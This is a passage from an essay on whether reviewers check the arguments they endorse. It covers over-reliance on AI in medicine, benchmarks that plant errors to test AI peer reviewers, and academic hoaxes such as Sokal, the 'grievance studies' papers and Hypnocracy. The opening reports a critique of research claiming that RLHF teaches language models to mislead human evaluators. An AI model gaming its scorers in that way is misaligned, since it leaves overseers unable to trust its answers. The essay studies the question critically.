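It is now much less clear whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 86% to 88% of examples. The scoring model never saw the passage. The trained model could therefore learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text and made other changes, such as using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent gaming of the scores disappeared.

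They corrected only the second of the three settings in the table and did not repeat the experiment with people, so Wen and colleagues' evidence that reviewers approved more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. Wen and colleagues' broader claim, that standard training teaches models to mislead, needs new evidence.

### Trusting an AI that is usually right

In all these experiments, accepting a wrong answer counts as a failure, but it may have been reasonable. If Dratsch's radiologists could tell that the first ten suggestions were correct, they had good grounds to trust the eleventh. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting the next result from a run of earlier ones. For someone who began with no idea of the system's accuracy, it gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the eleventh suggestion was right.

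On the next 40 mammograms, a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The published rates imply that the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The inexperienced group accepted the most wrong suggestions, but would still have scored higher overall by accepting every suggestion.

Real systems show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which physicians working with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, in which people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

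Experts can also trust an AI too little. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a panel judged 92% of an AI's outputs for 1,000 serious alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the encounters. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. So a philosopher who rejects an AI's argument may have checked it no more carefully than one who accepts it.

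Over-reliance means trusting an AI more than its record justifies, or ignoring a warning sign in the case at hand. Someone who accepts a reliable source's advice without checking it may be doing neither. But her acceptance gives others no further evidence that the advice is right, just as a blind follower's agreement adds nothing to a guru's opinion.

The physicians answered every question both before and after seeing CORA's answer, which makes it possible to measure how much of this information is lost. The table is derived from the published counts for 736 decisions, including 92 where CORA was wrong.

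| | Before seeing CORA's answer | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Agreement with CORA when it was right | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Agreement with CORA when it was wrong | at most 47.8% | at most 66.3% |
| Effect of agreement on the odds that CORA is right | at least × 1.54 | at least × 1.35 |

CORA made the physicians more accurate, though they would have done even better by copying it every time, since it was right in 87.5% of the decisions. But they became less useful for catching its mistakes. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians had the right answer 48 times before they saw CORA's and only 31 times afterwards. In the other 44, the physicians were also wrong at first, and none ended up with the right answer.

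The bottom row probably understates the loss. Its figures are minimums, because a physician who was wrong may have chosen a wrong answer other than CORA's. Such answers were presumably more common before the physicians saw CORA's answer, so the true multiplier for their first answers is probably well above 1.54.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical safety, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept an AI's remaining errors without noticing them. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an AI's output is harder to check independently, which is a concern for philosophy.

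Anyone using physicians to check an AI should therefore ask for their answers before showing them the AI's, even though their answers are more accurate after they see the AI's. Philosophers can likewise say what they think of a conclusion before reading an argument for it, but they can't judge the argument without reading it.

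## How convincing errors are made: lessons from tests of AI reviewers

A study of whether philosophers check the arguments they endorse needs arguments with known flaws, and suitable flaws are hard to make. If a flaw is too obvious, everyone finds it and the study can't separate careful readers from careless ones. If it is too slight, a reviewer who doesn't mention it may have correctly judged that it doesn't matter.

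Since 2025, researchers who plant errors have mostly done so to test AI systems that review papers. An AI review can cost less than a dollar, so researchers can try hundreds of errors and discard the ones that don't work, which journal editors who rely on volunteer referees can't do.

### Deletions and insertions

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. He first worked with Anthropic's model Claude to list 62 categories of error, from statistical mistakes to conclusions that generalise too far. His first set of errors was too simple, and the AI models he tested caught them all.

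Litvak produced harder errors by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. He removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure from another. Deletions are harder to catch because the reader has to work out what is missing, with no wrong statement on the page to recognise. Litvak cites earlier work in which AI models struggled to identify deleted passages even when given the original document.

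The table gives the results for general-purpose models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and for two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| System | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
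| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, so some of the differences between systems may reflect how readily they comment. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right and had no clean copies for comparison.

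Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. If every error had been equally hard and the systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100, so some errors must have been unusually hard for every system.

The seven errors that nobody caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and having reported all measures and exclusions. A careful referee might ask for these, but an honest paper can lack them. The deletion gives readers less reason to trust the paper without making anything in it false. A reviewer might notice such an omission and decide not to complain, like the mathematicians who silently filled a gap in a student's proof.

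Some deletions make a text false. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) deleted "for several leptonic channels" from an astrophysics paper's description of cited evidence about dark matter. The phrase limited the evidence to some of the ways in which dark matter particles might annihilate. Without it, the sentence attributes to the cited work a result about all of them. Deleting "in most cases" from a summary of another philosopher's view would have the same effect, and a reviewer could not excuse it as a gap that any competent reader would fill.

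### Serious errors and noticeable ones

Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four versions of each, one clean and three altered. Each altered copy contained one error in each of four areas: citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as wording and consistency. Across the three copies, each type appeared once at each of three severities, which the team labelled subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle citation error might slightly change a figure from another paper, while a blatant one might reverse that paper's conclusion. This gave 180 errors in machine learning and 177 in astrophysics, where one paper had too few equations to alter.

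The table shows average detection rates in astrophysics and then machine learning, leaving out two small specialised models that caught almost nothing.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 22% | 13% / 31% | 24% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 57% | 59% / 70% | 72% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 55% | 40% / 59% | 59% / 64% |
| General | 54% / 71% | 41% / 45% | 69% / 81% |

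In the general category, systems caught "subtle" errors more often than "clear" ones. The subtle errors included typos, such as "affect" for "effect", which do little harm but are easy to see. The clear errors included references to nonexistent evidence. The team added one such reference to a paper, writing that "shorter baselines showed visibly degraded phase stability in our preliminary checks", although the paper reported no such checks. An experimenter should therefore rate how much an error matters separately from how hard it is to find, and measure the difficulty in a pilot study.

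Difficulty also depends on what reviewers are told to do. The next table compares four of the twelve systems, again with astrophysics first. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that can run programs and fetch papers. Skepthical is the team's own system and combines models from three companies.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |
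| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 9% / 16% | 42% / 42% | 19% / 24% | 44% / 56% | 29% / 34% |

Claude Code caught fewer than half as many errors when given only a one-sentence request for a referee report as it did with detailed instructions. Similarly, a pilot study that tells philosophers to look for mistakes will make the errors seem easier to catch than they would be for someone asked only for her opinion of a paper.

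Citation errors were the hardest to catch in astrophysics. Skepthical always looks up the cited papers. Claude Code could have done so but never did, and the medical referees apparently didn't check the trial register either. In machine learning, other systems matched Skepthical, partly because the models' training had covered more of the literature. An experimenter testing whether a philosopher looks up sources should therefore misreport one that the philosopher is unlikely to know well.

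Zubeldia and colleagues also measured false alarms, but they reported the share of complaints about clean copies that were clearly wrong, not the share of sound items that drew a complaint. For all but the two small models, this share was below 9% in astrophysics and between 3.5% and 22.7% in machine learning. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% clearly wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. They did not break false alarms down by severity because the clean copies contained no planted errors.

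Those copies still had many flaws. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and the checks rejected only three as clearly wrong. The others were real problems or open to dispute. The AI judges that assessed general complaints often disagreed (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58 in astrophysics) but agreed closely about whether a review had mentioned a particular planted error (about 0.9). It is therefore safer to count only objections to the altered passage, in the clean copy as well as the flawed one.

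### Errors that undermine the main claim

Spotting a typo is poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the argument. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) took 623 papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference and had two AI models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, list each paper's main claims and plant errors meant to undermine them. They asked the models for mistakes that real authors might make and that a reader could detect from the text alone, and ruled out direct contradictions between neighbouring sentences.

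One of the altered papers is about conference reviewers who collude by bidding to review one another's work. Conference software scores each possible pairing of reviewer and paper. In the simplified version below, T measures how closely the paper matches the reviewer's research, from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if she bid on the paper and 0 if she didn't.

| Original passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|
| Score = ½ × T × 2^b, based on the function used at the NeurIPS conference in 2016 | Score = ½ × T + 0.1 × b, based on the function used at the NeurIPS conference in 2016 |

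In the original, a bid doubles the score. A reviewer with T = 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, rises from 0.26 to 0.52 by bidding, above a perfectly matched reviewer who didn't bid (0.50). With the altered formula she reaches only 0.36 and would rank below any non-bidder with T above 0.72. The change undermines the claim that colluders could get up to 30% of their target papers without detection, because bidding would give them much less influence.

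I doubt this is a fair test, though the formula looks harmless. If the experiment had really used the weaker bonus, the paper would have reported whatever results followed. A reader might find 30% surprisingly high, but she would have to rerun the experiment or look up the 2016 function to be sure of the error. Philosophical arguments mostly avoid this problem, because a reader can usually tell from the text alone whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

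Most of the errors the models wrote were too easy to detect. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors and rejected about four fifths of them when asked to screen them. The team then gave each altered paper to a fresh copy of the model, told it that someone had tried to break a claim, and discarded any error it found. After this screening and some technical losses, only 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's were left. The discarded errors the team inspected involved trivial mathematics, direct contradictions, obviously unworkable methods or conflicts with well-known principles. Errors like these could still be used as the easy items in a set that needs a range of difficulty.

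The final set had 713 errors, each in a different altered paper. GPT-5, the best of five models, located 39% of the errors when it could list ten suspicious passages, but only 9% with its first choice. A model got credit for pointing to the right passage even if it misunderstood what was wrong there. For the paper on collusion, xAI's Grok 4 got credit because the altered formula was one of seven passages it listed, several of which were ordinary descriptions of the data. A human referee who only called the scoring rule "questionable" would deserve less credit than one who explained why the bonus was too small.

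### Traces of the edit

A reviewer may notice signs of editing instead of the error itself. Zubeldia and colleagues' software accepted a change only if the original wording occurred exactly once, the citations stayed intact and the document still compiled. These checks remove technical traces, but an altered passage can also conflict with the rest of the paper. In one abstract, the team changed the number of dwarf galaxies studied from 14 to 140, but the main text and a table still gave 14, so a reader could catch the error without understanding any astrophysics.

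Real authors make such slips too. But an author who misunderstands something usually gets it wrong throughout, so a change in only one place imitates a misunderstanding poorly. Xi and colleagues let their models alter several passages to make one error consistent. A philosopher who plants an equivocation should also adjust the introduction, the examples and the replies to objections, so that the whole paper reads as if its author had missed the shift in meaning.

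The new sentences may also sound different from the original ones, especially if an AI model wrote them. An experimenter can have the same writer reword the corresponding sentences in the clean copy without changing their meaning, so that any difference in style is about the same in both copies.

Reviewers may also recognise the original paper, as some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers did. Xi and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing papers newer than most of the models' training data, and Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers newer than all of it. For human reviewers, the nearest equivalent is an unpublished manuscript.

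### Experts who confirm the error

Filtering planted errors for difficulty can raise the share that aren't really errors, because a harmless change is especially likely to survive the filter. If 1% of the changes are harmless and all of them survive, while only 5% of the real errors do, about 17% of the surviving changes will be harmless. Experts should therefore check that the changes are real errors both before and after the filtering.

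Xi and colleagues had machine learning researchers examine 118 of their errors, and 110 were valid. The other eight only restated assumptions, simplifications or limitations already in the paper. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including economics, mathematics and genomics, and checked 40 of the errors by hand. They judged 33 to be real errors, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors.

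The best system in that study caught 71.6% of the planted errors. If the audited sample was typical and only its 33 confirmed errors should have been flagged, a perfect reviewer would have scored about 82.5%, so the system was closer to perfect than its score suggests. The planted errors included circular arguments, invalid inferences and missing cases, and the best system caught about 70% of these. Of the errors in these projects, they are the most similar to flaws in philosophy.

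In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) relied more on experts. They assembled five sets of sound and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. For one set of difficult science questions, an AI model drafted the flawed solutions and specialists, most of them with doctorates, revised all but 33 of the 198. The specialists tried to make each flaw subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, but clear enough that other experts would agree which step contained the first error.

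It was hard to get agreement on the first error. A language model that could compare the sound and flawed solutions identified the same first error as the specialists 74% of the time, compared with 93% for a set of simpler problems. Before the study begins, the experimenter should therefore ask several philosophers to explain what is wrong with each argument, and then credit a reviewer with detecting the error if the reviewer gives any explanation the philosophers accept.

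Recchia and colleagues also scored noticing an error separately from explaining it. In one test, a lawyer flagged 82% of the flawed sentences in AI-written legal arguments, but gave the same explanation as the reference reviewers for only 59%. Some of the other explanations may have been good, since a sentence can have more than one fault and an AI model decided whether explanations matched.

Experts found it particularly hard to explain errors in arguments with true conclusions. Programmers read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. Their explanations of the error matched the reference answer 60% of the time when the conclusion was wrong, but only 26% of the time when the conclusion was right and the reasoning was bad. However, even the experts who set the reference answers often disagreed about the cases with right conclusions. Flawed arguments for plausible conclusions may therefore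 be the hardest items in a philosophical set, and a wrong conclusion would give reviewers a clue that they rarely have in ordinary philosophy.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Litvak thinks the most important weakness of his test is that nobody knows how closely his planted errors resemble those in real papers, or how common each kind of real error is. He spread the planted errors evenly across his categories, but authors presumably make some kinds more often than others.

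In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published papers in AI research and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Of these, 54% concerned mathematics or formulas, 31% text, 9% tables or figures and 5% cross-references. These proportions cover only the mistakes that the checker could find, so faulty reasoning would seem rarer than it is if the checker often missed it.

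Litvak suggests using planted errors to correct for this. If a system catches 10% of the planted errors of some type, one could multiply the number of errors of that type it finds in real papers by ten. He notes that this fails for types that no system can catch. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones of the same type, which nobody has established.

None of these projects compared planted and natural errors directly, as OpenAI's researchers did with bugs in code. Recchia and colleagues come closest, because their medical set contains mistakes that an AI model made by itself. In that set, a clinician rejected 44% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones, so the clinician's approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.7. But the planted errors were in other subjects, so a comparison can't separate the effect of an error's origin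 from the effect of its subject.

AI models may also plant unrepresentative errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may write mistakes that other models easily notice, which would make AI reviewers look better than they are. Xi and colleagues' filter has the opposite effect because it keeps the errors that a model overlooked. Neither method shows which errors a human expert would find hard to spot.

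Human reviewers also look for different things than AI reviewers do. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 70 real papers and found that humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. A set of altered numbers and formulas would therefore mostly test the kind of checking that AI reviewers do more of, and a philosopher could easily find the errors by pasting the text into one of these systems. Many serious objections in philosophy concern the whole argument, for example that it assumes what it sets out to prove.

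A set of philosophical test items could include some natural errors for comparison with the planted ones. Xi and colleagues note that authors who withdraw a paper often don't say exactly what was wrong with it. An experimenter could instead ask philosophers for drafts they abandoned after discovering a mistake. The sample would still include only mistakes that someone had found, but each philosopher would have believed her argument when she made the mistake, and she could say where the argument went wrong.

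## Hoax papers in philosophy and the humanities

Hoaxers also put known flaws into texts, but usually to embarrass a journal or a field, not to measure how well reviewers check. A hoaxer submits a paper she considers worthless and reveals the hoax after a journal publishes it. She rarely submits a sound paper for comparison, so an acceptance can mean that the reviewers overlooked the flaw, that they approve almost anything, or that they don't agree it is a flaw.

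### Sokal and the Badiou hoax

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a paper in the cultural studies journal *Social Text* arguing that modern physics undermines the idea of a reality independent of human beings. He then announced that he had deliberately included nonsense in it. The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz (2020) points out that *Social Text* didn't use peer review, although many people took the hoax as a failure of peer review. The journal's editors were preparing a special issue on dialogue between disciplines and wanted a contribution from a respected physicist. They asked Sokal for changes, he refused, and they published the paper anyway.

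Sokal's credentials may have influenced the editors more than his argument did, much as Gowers's name made mathematicians more confident about the digits of π. Testing this would have required sending the same text to similar editors under an unknown name. One acceptance also doesn't show that a field has lower standards than others. Lagerspetz mentions that respected physics journals published papers by the Bogdanoff twins that many physicists considered meaningless.

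Philippe Huneman and Anouk Barberousse, two philosophers working in France, invented a Romanian scholar called Benedetta Tripodi and wrote a paper under her name about gender and set theory, in the style of the French philosopher Alain Badiou. The journal *Badiou Studies* published it, then retracted it when they revealed the hoax in 2016. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch (*Philosophy journal spoofed, retracts hoax article*, 2016) that the paper had been peer reviewed, but did not describe the reviewers' comments or any changes they wanted. He blamed underfunding, overstretched staff and the experimental nature of the issue.

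Huneman and Barberousse replied that their paper was too close to ordinary writing about Badiou for its acceptance to be a fluke. In their view, such writing uses words as "tags" that echo Badiou, when it should draw inferences from premises that everyone understands. They could have tested this by mixing the parody with sincere papers on Badiou and asking specialists which ones made sense. If the specialists couldn't tell the parody from the sincere papers, that would have strongly supported the hoaxers' claim; otherwise, the acceptance would look more like one journal's mistake.

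The hoax also lacked a flaw that both sides would recognise. Spera and Peña-Guzmán (2019), in *The Anatomy of a Philosophical Hoax*, argue that it was an attempt to impose a partisan idea of philosophy and discredit the whole continental tradition, to which Badiou belongs. Whether or not that was the aim, a style of writing is a poor planted error. Philosophers who miss an invalid inference will usually admit the mistake when someone points it out, but a hoax written in Badiou's vocabulary gives his admirers no such reason to abandon that vocabulary.

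### Twenty papers and seven acceptances

Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian carried out the largest hoax to expose what they call "grievance studies", meaning gender studies, critical race theory and related fields. Lindsay and Boghossian had already placed a hoax in a journal that charged authors a fee, and they later accepted that this proved little about gender studies. For the new project, they planned to submit almost only to ranked journals, pay no fees, and admit the hoax if an editor or reviewer asked about it. They ended the project early, in 2018, after journalists began investigating the invented author of a paper on dog parks.

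*Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), the hoaxers' own report in Areo, lists 20 papers, of which journals had accepted seven, seven were still in progress, and the hoaxers had given up on six. Lagerspetz reconstructed the project from the hoaxers' published correspondence and found 21 final decisions by journals. He also cites a tweet in which Lindsay mentioned 48 submissions, apparently including early attempts that the published records leave out. The success rate depends heavily on which of these figures one uses.

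| What is counted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Papers accepted or abandoned | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| Submissions with a final decision | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| All submissions, by Lindsay's figure | 7 of 48 | 15% |

The acceptance rate per paper is a poor measure of reviewers, because the hoaxers could send a rejected paper to another journal. If each journal had an independent 15% chance of accepting a paper, a hoaxer who tried up to five journals would have a 56% chance of getting it accepted.

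The 33% acceptance rate for decided submissions is fairer to reviewers. But as with the invented migraine trial, nobody knows how often the same reviewers would have accepted sound work. An acceptance could therefore multiply the odds that a paper is sound by as much as three, or it could be no evidence of soundness. According to al-Gharbi (2018), most earlier studies that sent fake submissions to social science journals did have control groups.

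The project's first phase was the closest it came to including a comparison. The hoaxers first tested whether well-regarded journals would publish obvious hoaxes, and after a few months of failure concluded that they would not. These journals therefore did not accept just anything, but the early papers were amateurish as well as absurd, and editors may have rejected them for the amateurishness alone.

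Lagerspetz found that the journals that accepted hoax papers had an average impact factor of 0.891, compared with 1.583 for those that rejected them. Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Prestigious journals tend to reject more papers of every kind, so this difference doesn't show that they are better at catching hoaxes. Showing that would require submitting a sound paper for comparison, as would supporting the hoaxers' own claims. Lagerspetz also couldn't tell how the hoaxers had chosen their journals. The hoaxers tried no other fields, so they can't show that the ones they targeted are easier to fool.

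### Reviewers who changed the papers

The medical editors who planted errors gave every reviewer the same text, but the 2018 hoaxers revised theirs in response to reviews. Lagerspetz counted 37 reviews of 11 manuscripts, which averaged 1,037 words and made 97 suggestions for further reading in total. One manuscript went through six reviews before a journal accepted it, and a reviewer praised its author for responding carefully to comments. Lagerspetz concludes that the project mainly tested whether three people trained in mathematics, philosophy and history could learn, with the reviewers' help, to write plausible papers in neighbouring fields. In his longer article, *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020), he adds that the boundary between a serious paper and a hoax gradually blurred.

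The hoaxers think the reviewers' comments are often more revealing than the acceptances, because reviewers frequently asked for more political bias. Their records contain evidence for and against this view. One reviewer contributed the term "transhysteria" to a paper that the hoaxers considered ludicrous. But another paper claimed that four men had watched pornography for a year and repeatedly taken a test of unconscious bias, and a reviewer told the authors to remove the statistics because "it makes no sense to undertake quantitative analysis for four people".

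The hoaxers reported that reviewers questioned only one statistic, which was about dogs. The objection to the four-person sample contradicts this, and so does the hoaxers' own note that a reviewer had questioned another paper's data. The reviewer of the pornography paper still wanted it published in some form, apparently because she thought the authors could repair it.

### Whether the planted flaws were flaws

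In *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, the cognitive scientist Geoff Cole (2021) argues that the hoaxers should have checked whether other people found their ideas absurd. He and a colleague showed 400 adults a one-sentence summary of the hoaxers' paper on "fat bodybuilding", which proposed that fat people display their bodies in non-competitive events. Only 9.8% called the idea ludicrous, and most agreed with it.

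This doesn't show that the paper deserved publication. A popular conclusion can rest on a bad argument, just as the true theorems shown to mathematicians in Weber's study had invalid proofs. A better check would have been to show scholars the supposedly bad passages and ask what, if anything, was wrong with them.

Some of the absurd proposals that the hoaxers attributed to their papers weren't in them. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023), Cole compares the papers with the hoaxers' later descriptions of them. The hoaxers said one paper advocated making white students sit on the floor in chains, but it suggested inviting students to wear "(light) chains" in a voluntary simulation. They said the dog-park paper recommended training men like dogs, but the paper called the training "purely metaphorical", so its reviewers can't have overlooked a literal proposal.

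The one paper accepted by a philosophy journal is an especially doubtful test of whether philosophers check arguments. *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, accepted an essay arguing that hoaxes aimed at social justice scholarship are unethical and protect privilege. The hoaxers wanted to show that the journal would welcome an attempt to shut down criticism. But Cole quotes Justin Weinberg, the editor of Daily Nous, who described one of the papers, apparently this essay, as "a reasonable synthesis of others' ideas about oppression and humor". If he is right, the paper *Hypatia* accepted was competent, even though its authors were insincere.

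Five of the 20 papers, including three of the seven that journals accepted, contained invented data, which a referee has little chance of detecting by reading. The hoaxers replied that their data were preposterous as well as false, since the dog-park paper reported examining almost 10,000 dogs in 1,000 hours. Cole points out that this is only ten dogs an hour, and that real researchers have spent a year observing dogs mating. A reviewer asked for more detail about the methods, and the hoaxers supplied it.

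Letting specialists decide what counts as a flaw isn't always enough. A blog post critical of the hoax, published by LSE (2018), accepted that scholars in the targeted fields consider subjectivity more rigorous than objectivity, but denied that this was a problem. A commenter who wrote as one of the hoaxers replied that the post had confirmed their claim. The commenter has a point, because a field's own experts can't expose a mistake they all make. But outsiders can also be wrong about a field, and an accepted hoax paper doesn't show which side is right.

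### The hoaxers' defence

Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian admitted from the start that their study was not "particularly controlled". They called it reflexive ethnography, meaning that they learned about an academic culture by taking part in it. In their 2021 journal reply to Cole, *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, they defended their methods but agreed with him that the project should not be understood as a set of hoaxes. On this view, the papers imitated what the targeted fields normally publish. An acceptance would show that the imitation was good, but they would still need a separate argument that the originals are bad.

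Cole quotes the hoaxers as saying that they had no control group because rigorous scholarship takes several months to produce. Writing sound papers in several fields is indeed difficult, but the hoaxers could have asked sincere scholars for unpublished manuscripts, or written versions of their own papers without the claims they considered absurd.

The hoaxers also compared themselves to people who carry fake passports through border control to test its security. Cole objects that border guards are constantly looking for fakes, whereas reviewers assume that authors are honest. Even so, one fake passport that gets through proves, without a control group, that the border can be breached. Measuring how often guards stop fakes requires counting every attempt to use one, and measuring whether they can tell fakes from real passports also requires counting how many genuine travellers they turn away.

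The hoaxers went further than this in their conclusions, although they were more careful than some of their supporters. They said that most scholarship is sound and that their results did not show academia as a whole to be corrupt. But they claimed that particular fields have a serious problem, and in Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), two of them called the project an "audit", though an auditor would normally select items by a stated rule and report all the results.

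### One flawed paper at 304 publishers

John Bohannon came closer to an audit in 2013 when, for the magazine *Science*, he submitted versions of a fake scientific paper to open-access publishers. Open-access journals are free to read, and many charge authors instead of readers. Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open-access publishing* (2013) describes the paper's flaws as blatant. Unlike the flaws in the humanities hoaxes, they did not depend on a dispute about what a field should value.

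Bohannon also chose his targets more systematically. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) explains that he filtered two lists, a directory of open-access journals and Jeffrey Beall's list of possibly predatory publishers. This left 167 publishers from the directory, 121 from Beall's list and 16 on both. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it and 29 seemed to be defunct.

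Among the journals that reached a decision on Bohannon's flawed paper, 62% accepted it. Like the 2018 hoaxers, he submitted no sound paper for comparison, but the high acceptance rate still limits how much an acceptance can show. Even if the journals accepted every sound paper they received, an acceptance would multiply the odds that a paper is free of such flaws by at most 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6. An acceptance could be much stronger evidence in the 2018 hoax, where the acceptance rate was 33% and the same calculation gives a limit of about 3.

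Bohannon's study can't show that open-access journals are worse than subscription journals. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting" and Pre-Green Fee-Based Fool's Gold*, pointed out that that comparison would require submitting the paper to subscription journals too, perhaps matched for age and impact factor. He still expected open-access journals to accept it more often, because they rely on fees.

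### A philosopher who did not exist

*Ipnocrazia* ("Hypnocracy"), a book about how digital media manipulate people's sense of reality, came out in Italy in January 2025. Its supposed author was Jianwei Xun, a young philosopher from Hong Kong who lived in Berlin. On 4 April the journalist Sabina Minardi revealed in the magazine *L'Espresso* that Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher and publisher, had invented Xun. According to El Cronista's *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA*, Colamedici had used ChatGPT and Claude to create him.

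People responded to the book in quite different ways, so it would be misleading to describe them all as deceived experts.

| Who | What they did | What they were endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| Colamedici | Published the Italian original | His own book |
| Gianluca Misuraca, a specialist in technology policy | Introduced the idea of hypnocracy at a round table in Cannes in February | The usefulness of the concept |
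| *El País* | Reported on the round table | Perhaps only that the idea was newsworthy |
| *Le Figaro* | Interviewed "Xun" | That he was worth hearing from |
| *Philosophie magazine* | Bought the French rights, knowing how the book had been made | The book and the story behind it |

Colamedici's decision to publish the book is not evidence of whether anyone else checked it. Misuraca's use of the concept is better evidence that an outsider found it valuable, but someone can find a concept useful without having examined the book's argument for it. Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* reproduces an account in which *El País* came to cover the idea by reporting on the debate where Misuraca introduced it. Anyone who counted Misuraca's use and *El País*'s coverage as independent endorsements would be making the mistake that Goldman warned about with the guru and his follower.

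The book also sold well, with three reprints in a month, and EFE's *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025) reports that it was labelled "book of the year" in January. Neither the sales nor the label is an assessment of its reasoning, and a label given so early in the year seems more like promotion than critical judgment.

Readers had some reason to trust the author. ISPR's *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* quotes the biography that Colamedici wrote for Xun, which presented him as a philosopher and media theorist working on critical theory, digital studies and philosophy of mind. Nobody has shown how much the biography influenced Misuraca or the newspapers. To find out, Colamedici would have needed to give the same text to some readers under his own name and to others with its use of AI disclosed.

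*Hypnocracy* had an invented author, Xun, but Colamedici did not announce a planted error in its argument. Minardi became suspicious of the writing and exposed the hoax by checking the source, when she tried to contact Xun. A reader could have checked every argument in the book without discovering that Xun didn't exist, and Minardi's discovery doesn't show that any of the arguments fail.

Apart from Colamedici himself, *Philosophie magazine* is the only endorser in the table whose endorsement certainly did not depend on believing Xun was real. In *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts* (Lacroix, 2025), the magazine says it bought the rights because the book's origin and reception were so astonishing. That is a good reason to publish a book, but a publisher could have that reason and still think the argument is bad.

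## AI-written research judged beside human-written research

Nobody asked the people who praised *Hypnocracy* to compare it with a human philosopher's book on the same subject, which they might have praised just as warmly. Several studies of AI-written science have included comparable human-written texts as controls, though some matched the texts more closely than others.

### Proposals from 49 researchers and an AI system

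In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) went further than most to make the AI and human texts alike. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research proposal each. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a proposal on the same topic. All the proposals followed the same template. A language model then rewrote them in a single style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

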